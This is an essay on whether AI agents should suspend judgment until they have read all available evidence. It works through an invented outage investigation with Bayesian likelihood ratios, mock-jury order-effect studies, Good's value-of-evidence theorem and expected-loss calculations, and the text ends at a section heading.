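# Should AI agents withhold judgment until all available evidence has been read?

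## What it means for an agent to withhold judgment while it reads

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It chooses an action, such as running a search or opening a file, reads the text that comes back, and chooses again. Much of the work people now give agents is mostly reading. For example, an agent may go through a company's records to find out why a service failed. It forms a view at some point along the way and has to give an answer at the end. An agent withholds, or suspends, judgment when it deliberately keeps a question open while still inquiring into it. People who build and use agents disagree about how long an agent should do this. Philosophers have argued about suspended judgment in humans since the ancient sceptics. For agents, the answer also depends on how these systems actually behave when they receive evidence one document at a time.

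### How an agent reads

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final response or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final response.

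Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass. This takes four turns. If the user had set a limit of two, the agent would have stopped before making the edit.

An agent's prompt normally grows only at the end. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything the model writes after reading one document, including its reasoning, sits between that document and the next. The model chooses every later step based on this whole record, which includes its own remarks as well as the evidence.

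The context window limits this growth. It is the largest amount of text a model can handle in one call, input and output together, and engineers measure it in tokens, the small chunks into which software cuts text for a model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, an overview of a model from September 2026, gives a window of a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages at that rate. When a run nears the limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary.

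Even with that much room, agents seldom load everything at the start. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall information less accurately as the context window fills up, so many agents hold only file paths and links and load the text when they need it. They use file names, folders and timestamps to decide what to open first. They therefore read the evidence in pieces, and the order is rarely neutral, since it depends on how somebody named the files and on what the agent already suspects. According to the same guide, compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can lose a detail whose importance emerges only later, and a detail that doesn't fit the agent's current suspicion seems to me an obvious candidate.

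### An outage and eight documents

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its software at 14:00. Ten minutes later, an alarm goes off because customers cannot pay. The team asks an agent whether the release caused the outage and points it to a folder of eight documents.

The first document is the release record, which lists a change to the payment code. The second is a message from the engineer on duty, who blames the release. The next four bear little on the question: a system diagram, a batch of customer complaints, a staff rota and a page of contact details. In the seventh, a server log, the same payment errors begin at 13:40, twenty minutes before the release. The eighth is a report on an unrelated outage months earlier.

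An agent that stops after two documents will blame the release. If it reads on to the seventh, the log, it will have strong reason to look for another cause. The log isn't proof, because a server's clock can be wrong and a release can reach some machines early.

Agents already do this kind of work. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a case study of an agent that takes an engineer's description of an incident and builds hypotheses about the cause from architecture diagrams, logs and metrics. Such agents can make the kind of mistake that the example makes likely. In a case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on cloud incidents, a model correctly identified that file upload had failed but blamed a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across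 servers.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) sorts such mistakes into 16 types, based on runs of six open models on simulated failures. Three of these types would make an agent fail in the outage example: settling on one hypothesis too early, failing to revise a claim that later evidence contradicts, and getting the order of events wrong. Diagnoses were correct at least 15 percentage points less often when either of the first two occurred. This is a correlation, another model did most of the labelling, and the models tested were well behind today's best. I would use the study's list of mistake types but not rely on how often it found each one.

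### Five things that are easy to confuse

An agent that had to answer right after reading the second document would name the release. This is a leaning, and the agent can have it without writing anything down. In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel calls such attitudes transitional. They form while someone is still working something out, and they strengthen or weaken as the work continues. People do not normally assert them or act on them unless an interruption or a deadline forces them to. Staffel contrasts them with terminal attitudes, the conclusions of deliberation, which stay the same until new evidence comes in or somebody reopens the question.

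An agent can lean toward an answer and still suspend judgment. McGrath's *Being Neutral* defines suspending judgment as putting it off, with the aim of judging later or once certain conditions hold. In one example, a patient has suspicious spots on the skin. Earlier spots were all harmless, so the patient has good reason to think that these are too, but a definitive test will come back in a few days and it makes sense to wait for it. McGrath distinguishes this from agnosticism, which is having middling confidence. So an agent can be asked to withhold judgment without being asked to have no idea of the answer. That stricter demand would be hard to meet, because anyone can interrupt a model and make it guess.

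A provisional view is a leaning that the agent has stated with a probability and treats as open to change. In the outage case, the agent might note after the second document that the release is the most likely cause so far, give its probability, and add that six documents remain.

An agent has committed to an answer once what it reads can no longer change that answer, or once it acts on it. Suppose the agent opens the log, dismisses the 13:40 errors as noise and keeps blaming the release, as it would have done whatever the log contained. It had already committed, even if its notes still called the answer "provisional". Jane Friedman argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2015) that inquiring into a question entails suspending judgment on it. On that view, the agent had stopped inquiring several documents earlier, even though it kept opening files.

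An agent that settles on an answer early and never changes it has committed, even if the answer is right. Commitment is hard to spot while it happens. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each question and compared the model's internal states across the runs, treating similarity as a sign that the agent had settled. The states were about as similar on questions the agent usually got right as on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. An early commitment is therefore premature only if the agent makes it before reading evidence that should have changed its answer.

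Acting on a commitment is a further step, as when the agent rolls back the release and puts the old version of the shop online again. A cautious engineer might order the same rollback as a precaution while still in doubt, and that would not be acting on a commitment. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this step. It lets a coding agent read and search freely, but blocks edits and final submissions until the agent's record shows that it has looked at certain evidence, such as the other parts of the program that call the function it wants to change. The share of tasks solved rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points on a standard set of 500 coding problems. The system doesn't dictate the agent's conclusions, so it is possible to delay an agent's action without interfering with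 the view it is leaning toward. Xu and colleagues call any edit premature if it comes before the agent has examined the relevant evidence. This is a broader use of the word, since some of those edits will be correct.

An agent abstains at the end, when it has read all eight documents and reports that they do not settle the cause. McGrath calls deliberately not judging "refraining", and a person can refrain without putting anything off. If a friend asks you something and you realise that you don't know, for example, you can just drop the question. An agent could hold off until it had read everything and still be bad at abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes a test of 12 frontier models on 40 questions whose answers nobody could have known in advance, so declining was always correct. The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question,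 54.0% when they also saw a full panel of data, and 3.5% when the panel was about some other entity. Evidence that looked relevant led the models to answer even though it could not settle the questions, and a longer search will usually turn up more of it.

### What "all available evidence" covers

The phrase has at least three meanings, and whether an agent should wait for all of it depends on which one is in play.

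"Available evidence" can mean everything already in the context. If the team pastes all eight documents into the request, the model has the whole text before it starts writing, and waiting takes only some thought, so it should clearly wait. But it may still have to work out what the text implies. Staffel imagines a detective whose evidence already points to the gardener, but who would need another couple of hours of thinking to see it, and argues that the detective is justified in staying neutral in the meantime. Likewise, an agent with the log in its context may need to line up the times before it can conclude anything from them. Riddell and colleagues tested a set-up in which the model received all the alerts and a map of the system at once, and it often matched or beat the set-ups in which the model looked things up step by step. But that comparison can't isolate the effect of when the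 model makes its judgment, because some of the step-by-step runs failed for mechanical reasons such as hitting a cap on steps.

"All available evidence" can also mean everything in a named folder. The agent can list and count the files, and a person can check afterwards that it opened each one. If the folder holds eight short documents, I think the agent should still read them all before judging, unless an outage is costing so much per minute that somebody has to act first. But a folder of 80,000 logs will not fit in any context window, so the agent would have to work from summaries, and whether full reading is worth the effort depends on the stakes.

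"All available evidence" can also mean everything that a search could reach. There is no complete list of that evidence, and an agent that waited to read all of it would never answer. On this reading, the agent should not withhold judgment until it has read everything, and it needs a rule for stopping. It can still be responsible for evidence it never opened. Staffel notes that Jennifer Lackey and Sanford Goldberg both hold that evidence a person lacks, but should have had, can bear on whether a belief is justified. If an obvious search would have found the log, an agent that blamed the release without running that search has done something wrong, whereas an agent without permission to read the log has not. A sensible general definition of the available evidence is therefore everything relevant that the agent could read within the task's permissions and limits, whether or not it has opened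 it.

### Where the disagreement lies

An agent should reach the same verdict if the log comes first in the folder and the engineer's message seventh, because the evidence is the same. If the verdict changes only because the order did, that is an order effect. Primacy is the order effect of giving too much weight to the earliest items, and recency is that of giving too much to the latest. In the original order, primacy favours the release and recency favours the log, so an agent prone to recency could get this case right just because the log came late.

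There are three main positions on when an agent should judge. The first is that it should read all the available evidence before forming a judgment. The second is that it should form a provisional view early and revise it after each document. The third is that it should stop and answer as soon as more reading is no longer worth the effort.

People can hold any of these on general principles, but much of the dispute turns on facts about current models:

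1. Does the order of the evidence change the verdict?
2. Does giving an early answer distort how the model reads what comes later?
3. When do models settle on an answer?
4. Can agents tell when they have read enough?

On the last of these, papers report both models that answer too early and agents that search for too long. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes models that diagnose patients from evidence that arrives turn by turn. The cases have a marked sufficiency point, the first moment at which the evidence is enough to single out the right diagnosis. Some models answered before this point and got the case wrong. When given the evidence up to the sufficiency point, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of those cases, depending on the model, so in many of them a little more reading would probably have been enough. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes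 agents that answer questions by searching and that kept collecting confirmation after they could have determined the answer, until they ran out of turns.

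## The case for reading everything before judging

The strictest position is that an agent should read all the relevant evidence it can get before it forms a view. In the outage example, it would read all eight documents before considering whether the release was to blame. Philosophers and courts developed most of the arguments for this position with people in mind.

### Where the idea comes from

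The philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated one kind of probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. A hypothesis can therefore have one probability relative to two documents and another relative to three, and both can be correct. In 1950 Carnap used the requirement of total evidence to specify which probability a person should act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a person's fair betting odds at a given time come from the probability relative to all the relevant evidence that person has at that time.

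As an invented example, suppose the agent starts at even odds on whether the release caused the outage. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say the ratio is 3 for the release record and 2 for the engineer's message. If the two are independent, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The log shows errors beginning twenty minutes before the release, which would be very surprising if the release had caused them, so suppose its ratio is 1/60. The odds fall to 1 to 10, or about 9%. The 86% figure is still correct given only the first two documents, but an agent that has read the log and keeps using it breaks Carnap's rule.

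A different reason for keeping the question open comes from Jane Friedman's view that inquiring into a question entails suspending judgment on it. On this account, people suspend judgment about a question, such as what caused the outage, rather than a proposition, such as that the release caused it. Suspending judgment puts them in an inquiring state of mind, in which they are open to information that bears on the question even if they are not actively seeking the answer.

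The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), model wording from a US federal appeals court, have the trial judge tell jurors not to reach any conclusion "until all of the evidence is in". Jurors may not discuss the case before then, even with each other. The committee behind the wording worried that a juror who has voiced a view has a "stake" in it and may give too much weight to evidence that supports it. The Western District of Washington's *Preliminary Jury Instructions* (2021) ask jurors to wait even longer, until they have finished deliberating, before they decide.

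### The argument

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. A verdict should rest on all the relevant evidence that the agent has or can cheaply get.
2. An early verdict distorts how the agent finds and weighs later evidence.
3. Holding off prevents this distortion.
4. Waiting costs little when the documents are few and an error would be serious.

Therefore, when the documents are few and an error would be serious, the agent should read them all before judging. This conclusion does not cover cases where an error would be minor or the collection is large, such as the folder of 80,000 logs.

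### Using all the evidence without waiting for it

Carnap's requirement concerns only evidence that someone already has, so an agent that reads two documents and then reports 86% has fully met it. To show that the agent should open the other six, defenders must extend the requirement to evidence the agent can easily get, and there is a good argument for doing so. If a document takes no time or effort to read and the agent weighs it correctly, reading it cannot lead to a worse decision on average, because the agent can always keep the answer it would have given anyway.

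That is a reason to read everything before answering, but not a reason to avoid forming a view after the second document. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 1/10 in any order, so an agent that works out 75%, then 86%, then 9% reaches the same answer as one that reads everything and calculates once. Withholding judgment can therefore help only if agents update imperfectly.

In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Patrick Suppes questioned the ideal of using all the available evidence. He objected that statisticians often leave out part of their data because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and that deductive logic has no such requirement. The comparison with deduction is a fairly weak objection. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, but reading the log can lower an estimate from 86% to 9%, so reasoning from evidence needs a rule that deduction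 doesn't. The practical objection is harder to dismiss when the folder holds 80,000 logs. Even then, a weaker requirement still applies, which is that an agent may leave evidence out because there is too much of it, but not because of which side it favours.

Friedman's account doesn't establish that an agent should read everything before judging, either. It implies that an agent with a verdict is no longer inquiring, but it doesn't establish how long an agent ought to inquire. People also seem to look into things they already believe. For example, a bookkeeper who is sure of a total may add up the column again. If that counts as inquiry, an agent could blame the release after reading two documents and still check this view honestly against the log.

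### Whether an early verdict distorts the rest

Defenders of reading everything first can most easily cite the mock-jury experiments of Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), 248 students first watched a video, made for prospective jurors in Wisconsin, that warned them against hasty conclusions. As they then worked through a civil or a criminal case, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win. About 75% of them distorted new evidence to favour the side that was ahead. Among 148 people from a Wisconsin jury pool, 85% did so, and the distortion was about twice as large. The distortion also grew with confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo concluded that people should delay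 any overall judgment "as long as possible".

These participants all reported a leaning as they read, so the percentages can't show whether the harm came from having a leaning or from reporting it. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested the effect of reporting separately in two online studies, with 221 and 332 participants, who read about a theft from a company safe. Halfway through the evidence, about half were asked which verdict they were leaning towards. Stating a leaning had no significant effect on the final verdict or on the estimated probability of guilt.

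The people who stated a leaning later changed their views considerably. In the second study, about 60% of those who read the incriminating evidence first leaned towards conviction at the halfway point, against 12% of those who read the exonerating evidence first. By the end, the first group put the probability of guilt at about 53% and the second at about 64%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early views harden. But participants in every condition rated the evidence for their eventual verdict more highly afterwards than they had in a neutral setting beforehand, by 4% to 5% of the scale. So some distortion occurs even when nobody asks for an early view.

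A mock-trial study described by JD Supra, a legal publisher, casts similar doubt on the committee's worry about jurors having a stake in their views. Jurors in the study discussed the case before they had heard all the evidence. The evidence they heard after the discussion had relatively more influence on their verdict, but if the committee were right, it should have had less. Several states, including Arizona, now allow such discussion.

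However, jurors see all the evidence whatever they think of it, while an agent chooses what to open. An agent that suspects the release might keep opening release records and never reach the log. The jury studies cannot test this risk, which is probably the more serious one for agents. A rule to read every file removes it, even if the agent formed a view after the second document, because the agent's suspicions can then affect only the order of reading. Reading everything and withholding judgment are therefore separate remedies, and reading everything may produce much of the benefit that people credit to withholding judgment.

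### Jurors who were told to wait

The main evidence that withholding judgment isn't enough to prevent distortion is a 2005 experiment by Costabile and Klein. Mock jurors heard the same incriminating evidence from either the first witness or the last. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, report that those who heard it from the last witness returned more guilty verdicts. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, report that the jurors had been told to withhold judgment until the end. Later mock-jury studies in *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* also found a recency effect when the last of four pieces of evidence was strong.

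Waiting may have kept these jurors from forming an early verdict that influenced how they judged later testimony, which would have given the early testimony too much weight (primacy). But they still gave too much weight to the late testimony (recency).

Defenders can reply that the jurors' problem was memory. Costabile and Klein suggested that jurors could recall late testimony more easily when they decided. An agent with eight documents in its context can go back to any of them word for word, and defenders could ask it to do so before it answers. This reply is good for short folders but weaker for a long run in which the software has replaced the early documents with a summary, because the agent is then relying on something like a juror's memory.

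They can also point out that telling people to withhold judgment doesn't prove that they did. In one of the experiments in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), people predicted how many paintings they would need to see before they first knew whether they liked or disliked them. In general, people expected to consider more information than they did before deciding. The mock jurors may have tried to wait and failed without noticing. But if so, the instruction is less effective than the courts hope, and there is little reason to trust an agent's promise to keep an open mind.

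Qiao and Lagnado's own experiments give defenders some support. They gave 159 people a murder case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no significant order effect. This suggests that taking evidence in blocks helps, but it doesn't show that waiting until the end does, because the second group also gave a judgment halfway. In a follow-up, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a block, and again there was no significant order effect. Their early judgments seem to have done no lasting harm, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of fewer than fifty.

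The same experiments also give some support to judging piece by piece. Qiao and Lagnado used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to predict each person's answer from that person's own ratings of the evidence. The piece-by-piece judgments matched the predictions fairly well, but when the defence came last, the block group put the probability of guilt at 0.50, while their own ratings implied 0.63. People may be better at weighing one item than at combining several. However, this check would not detect a leaning that had already biased someone's ratings, as in Carlson and Russo's experiments.

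### What waiting costs

Reading eight short documents takes an agent very little compute, but the delay may cost the shop a lot of money while customers can't pay. Extra reading can also make the verdict less accurate, because a model's performance drops as its context window fills up. Most of the advice in Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, is based on this constraint. The argument that a document can't hurt if it takes no effort to read depends on the reader weighing everything correctly. In a real model's context, the staff rota and the page of contact details take up room and could make the model more likely to overlook the log. A few such pages will hardly matter, though several thousand might.

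If somebody could lose their job over the agent's report, an extra hour of reading is worthwhile, and a fixed rule to read everything may be better than letting the agent decide when to stop. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but make an exception where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. They aren't discussing how agents read files, but their test applies here. It would support a rule to read all of a small folder before a grave decision, but not for everyday searches.

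### What exactly the agent should hold back

"Withhold judgment" can mean that an agent must avoid forming a leaning toward a view, stating a view, or acting on one. People who defend the position often switch between these meanings, and some are harder for an agent to follow than others.

Carlson and Russo discussed telling jurors to avoid even a slight leaning until they had heard everything, and cited unpublished evidence that people can greatly reduce the bias once they know about it. An agent probably could not follow this rule, because if it were interrupted and asked for a guess, its answer would usually reflect what it had read so far. No one could confirm from the agent's notes that it had no leaning. Without a leaning, the agent would also lose its main guide to what to open next, which matters whenever it can't read everything.

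An agent can follow a rule against stating a view before reading all the evidence, and a person can check compliance by reading the record. The reason for the rule is arguably stronger for agents than for jurors, because whatever an agent writes becomes part of the prompt for every later step. To keep early views out of those prompts, the rule must cover the reasoning the model writes between tool calls as well as its messages to the user. That would be awkward, because a useful note such as "Payment errors began before the release" comes close to being a verdict. The rule would also hide a bad lead from a supervisor who might have corrected it.

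The rule against acting before reading everything is the easiest to follow because software can enforce it, as Xu and colleagues' system does for code edits. The agent can still form tentative views and take notes. An early view may still bias how it reads the rest, but the rule stops it from rolling back the release before it has seen the log.

### What developers tell their agents

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who write instructions for its Claude models, includes a sample instruction for coding agents never to speculate about code they have not opened, and to read relevant files before answering. This is close to a rule about reading first, but it covers only relevant files, and its purpose is to prevent made-up claims. It also makes an exception for when the model is "certain of the correct answer". An agent that felt certain after reading two documents could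 use that exception, and people who want agents to wait are worried about this kind of early certainty.

Elsewhere in the guide, the advice depends on the task. For long documents, Anthropic suggests having the model pull out relevant quotations before starting the task. In its example, a model collects passages from a patient's records and only then lists information that would help with a diagnosis. For complex research, Anthropic suggests that the model develop several competing hypotheses as it gathers data and track its confidence in its notes, which a rule against stating a view would forbid. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that can think for too long, Anthropic offers a sample prompt instructing it to choose an approach and commit to it unless new information directly contradicts its reasoning. The prompt is about how to tackle a problem, but a model might also apply it to judgments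 about what is true.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no rule about reading before answering. Its sample prompts encourage a "bias towards action" and tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. But they also tell it to stop and ask the user before irreversible or destructive actions, which is a limited version of a rule against acting too soon.

None of this guidance asks an agent to read everything first, and Anthropic has been moving away from fixed rules in general. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic now leaves more to the model's judgment and has the agent load information as needed instead of at the start. Coding evaluations might not catch an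 agent that blames the wrong release after reading two documents, so this is weak evidence about whether a rule to read everything first would help with investigations.

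## The case for judging along the way and the case for stopping early

Instead of reading everything before judging, an agent can judge provisionally and revise as it reads, or it can stop when further reading isn't worth the effort. One agent could do both, but the two approaches rest on different arguments with different weaknesses.

### Why order drops out

The case for judging along the way starts from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. To update on a document, the agent multiplies:

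odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

This follows from the ordinary version of the rule. The probability that the release caused the outage, given the log, equals the probability before reading the log that it did, times the probability of such a log if it did, divided by the overall probability of such a log. The same formula gives the probability that something else caused the outage. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the overall probability of the log, which is usually the hardest part to estimate, and leaves the odds form.

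We can assign a likelihood ratio to each of the eight documents in the outage example. The numbers are invented, and they differ a little from the earlier ones because they cover the whole folder. The agent starts at even odds. We'll assume the staff rota shows that a technician was also working on the payment servers that afternoon. This suggests another possible cause, so the rota gets a ratio of 1/2.

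| Document | Likelihood ratio | Odds, reading from the top | Probability, reading from the top | Probability, reading from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release record | 4 | 4 | 80% | 9% |
| 2. Engineer's message | 2 | 8 | 89% | 2% |
| 3. System diagram | 1 | 8 | 89% | 1% |
| 4. Customer complaints | 1 | 8 | 89% | 1% |
| 5. Staff rota | 1/2 | 4 | 80% | 1% |
| 6. Contact details | 1 | 4 | 80% | 2% |
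| 7. Server log | 1/40 | 0.1 | 9% | 2% |
| 8. Report on an old outage | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 50% |

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so all 40,320 possible reading orders end at odds of 0.1, or about 9%. But after two documents, an agent reading from the top of the folder is at 89%, and one reading from the bottom is at 2%. Both figures are correct given what each agent has read. Reading order makes no difference only when the agents have read the same documents, so file order in effect determines the verdict of an agent that stops after two.

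The documents don't have to be independent for this to work, but each ratio must account for what the agent has already read. Suppose the engineer blamed the release only because of the release record. An agent that has read the record then learns nothing from the message, so the message has a ratio of 1. An agent that reads the message first might give it a ratio of 2, but should then give the record a ratio of 2 instead of 4. The product is 4 in both cases, so the agent should be at 80% after two documents, not 89%. An agent that counts the same information twice will be overconfident whether it updates after every document or calculates once at the end.

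An agent that revises its judgment as it reads therefore loses nothing, and if the team needs an answer after the fourth document, the agent can give one with a probability attached. Tests that shuffle the order of the evidence show that real models don't update this neatly, but supporters of judging along the way would call that a reason to improve the updating.

Bayes' rule also limits what the agent may expect from documents it hasn't read. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a forum essay, points out that nobody can legitimately expect new evidence to raise their confidence in a fixed claim on average. An agent at 89% may think the rest of the folder will probably support the release, but it must then also allow for a small chance of a document that greatly lowers its confidence. The probable small rise and the improbable large fall must balance when each is weighted by its probability.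 If an agent's early probabilities tend to rise over many cases, they were too low, and a supervisor with enough old cases can check for this.

### When order should matter

The order in which documents were written or events happened is sometimes evidence. A folder might hold a refund policy from March and an amendment from June that replaces it. An agent that treats the two as equally authoritative has misunderstood them. The June text should prevail whichever one the agent opens first, because the dates are part of the documents. Similarly, in the outage case, it matters a great deal that the errors began at 13:40, before the release went out at 14:00, but not which of those facts the agent read first.

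When material has no dates, its position may be the only record of what came first. In a chat thread without timestamps, a message such as "ignore what I just sent" makes sense only in its original position, so shuffling the thread destroys evidence.

A party that chooses what to show first also reveals something by that choice. Suppose a software supplier under suspicion sends the agent ten test reports, with nine passes at the front and one failure at the back. The arrangement has its own likelihood ratio, separate from that of the contents, because a supplier with something to hide is probably more likely to bury the failure. The agent may therefore rightly reach a different verdict than if it had found the same reports in alphabetical order. If a file system set the order, the arrangement's ratio is 1 and the order should make no difference. Anyone testing a model for order effects needs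 cases like this, where the order means nothing, or they will mark good reasoning as a mistake.

### Reading with a hypothesis in mind

Bayes' rule shows only that judging early does no harm to a perfect reasoner. In practice, judging early may also help, because a reader with a hypothesis knows what to look for. The best-known evidence comes from *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), in which the psychologist Arthur Elstein, with Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, studied how physicians worked through cases, some of them with actors playing the patients. The physicians thought of a few possible diagnoses early in the consultation and used these to decide what to ask next, rather than collecting all the findings before making a diagnosis.

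An agent can do the same with the outage. Once it suspects the release, it can work out what must be true if the release was the cause. For example, the errors must have begun after 14:00. To check this, it can read the server log third instead of seventh, ahead of the system diagram, the complaints, the rota and the contact details.

But the same suspicion can narrow the search if the agent keeps opening documents about the release. The physicians Elstein studied had a similar problem. They commonly misread a finding as support for a diagnosis they already had in mind, when it was irrelevant or even pointed to a different one. Strong and ordinary diagnosticians alike formed hypotheses early, so the study doesn't show that doing so makes a diagnostician good.

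Whether a hypothesis helps or harms seems to depend on what the agent is trying to learn from the next document. The code changes behind a harmful release and a harmless one can look much alike to a quick reader, so reading them gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, which barely favors either hypothesis, even if the changes seem relevant. The log would probably look very different in the two cases. A sensible reader therefore opens the document whose contents would differ most depending on which hypothesis is true.

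To do that, the agent needs at least one specific rival hypothesis. "Something else caused it" is too vague to predict what a log would contain, while "the payment provider was down" predicts errors that start when the provider failed. This is a good reason to develop competing hypotheses, as Anthropic's sample research prompt tells the model to do. The prompt also tells the model to criticise its own approach regularly and keep a "hypothesis tree" in a file, so that the rivals remain available even if the software compacts the context. Anthropic gives no figures there for how well this prevents a narrow search, so the advice is worth trying but unproven.

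### Good's theorem on free evidence

The case for stopping early starts from a theorem that seems to favour reading everything. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about Carnap's view of probability. The puzzle is why anyone should act on a probability based on eight documents rather than one based on two, if both are correct. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had asked much the same question in 1931. In one of her examples, a card drawn from a full pack lies face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Somebody then notices a mark on the back, and only a fifth of marked cards are court cards,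 so the chance is now 1/5. Most people would rather bet using the second figure. Hosiasson, like Good, answered that betting on fuller information brings an expected gain at least as large as betting on less.

Good's proof compares two plans. An agent that decides now has to pick one verdict and live with it whatever the unread document contains. An agent that reads first can pick the best verdict for each thing the document might contain. For every possible content, that pick is at least as good as the single verdict, so it is also at least as good on average. Write E for the possible contents, A for the possible verdicts, and EU for expected utility, which is the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. Then:

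max over A of [ Σ P(E) × EU(A given E) ] ≤ Σ P(E) × [ max over A of EU(A given E) ]

The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of reading first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules. If it can choose the best rules for each US state separately, total income can't be lower than if it imposes the best single set on all of them. The two sides are equal when the same verdict is best whatever the document contains.

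The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Reading costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Reading does not change the facts on which the decision depends. A heavy diagnostic test on a struggling server could break this condition by making the outage worse.
- Knowing the answer does not make any option better or worse in itself. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines choosing between a crime novel and a biography, with a free chance to learn who the villain is first. Learning it would spoil the novel.
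- The agent knows exactly what it has learned.
- The agent will update correctly, will then choose the best option, and knows all this beforehand.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the fourth assumption with the example of a clock that has one hand and sixty unmarked positions. A glance can place the hand only to within one position on either side. A viewer is offered two bets, one that the hand is at an odd number and one that it is at an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins, so neither is worth taking without a look. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes 67% confident of "even" and buys the losing bet. The viewer buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, so taking a free look guarantees a loss of 60 cents. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way, and few documents in a folder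 resemble the clock.

The last assumption on the list is the main concern for language models, because they recall less accurately as their context fills up. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that the theorem can also fail for people who forget things, take signals at face value, think wishfully or cling to their opinions.

### What the log is worth

Reading always takes some time, so an agent that wants to stop at the right point has to compare the time a document takes with the value of reading it. This comparison is easy in the outage example.

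After two documents, the agent puts the odds that the release is to blame at 8 to 1, or 89%. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 100, in any unit, and a right one carries none. If the agent answers now, it will blame the release, with a one-in-nine chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 11.1.

Suppose it could open the server log first. The log will show payment errors from before the release with probability 0.02 if the release is to blame, perhaps because a server's clock is wrong, and with probability 0.8 if it is not. (Dividing 0.02 by 0.8 gives the ratio of 1/40 used above.) There are two cases to consider:

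| What the log shows | Chance of this | Probability that the release is to blame | Best verdict | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before the release | 10.7% | 16.7% | Not the release | 1.8 |
| No errors before the release | 89.3% | 97.5% | The release | 2.2 |

The expected loss falls from 11.1 to 4.0, so reading the log is worth up to 7.1. If the delay costs the shop one unit a minute and the log takes two minutes to read, the agent should read it. If the delay costs five units a minute, it should answer now. (The 16.7% is higher than the 9% in the earlier table because this agent has skipped the rota.)

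By the same reasoning, a document that could not change the verdict is worth nothing. This is obvious for the page of contact details, but it can also be true of the rota, which is relevant. Suppose the rota would show a technician at work on the payment servers with probability 0.2 if the release is to blame and 0.4 if not. The odds would fall from 8 to 4 if it showed a technician there and rise to 10.7 if it didn't. The agent would blame the release either way, and its expected loss would stay at 11.1. At odds of 8, with both kinds of error equally bad, only a document that might have a likelihood ratio below 1/8 is worth anything on its own.

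The log is worth more to an agent that is less sure. An agent that was 80% sure after reading the rota would have an expected loss of 20 if it answered at once and 5.6 if it read the log first. The log would be worth 14.4 to it, about twice the earlier figure.

An agent at 89% has an expected loss of 11.1, so even a source that settled the question for certain could reduce its loss by no more than that. If reading each document adds 0.1 to the loss, reading the remaining six adds only 0.6, and the agent may as well read them all. On a small folder, then, people who want agents to stop early can agree with those who want them to read everything. But reading a folder of 80,000 logs, at 0.01 each, would add 800, far more than the 11.1 it could save, so the agent should choose a few logs well.

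### Rules for when to stop

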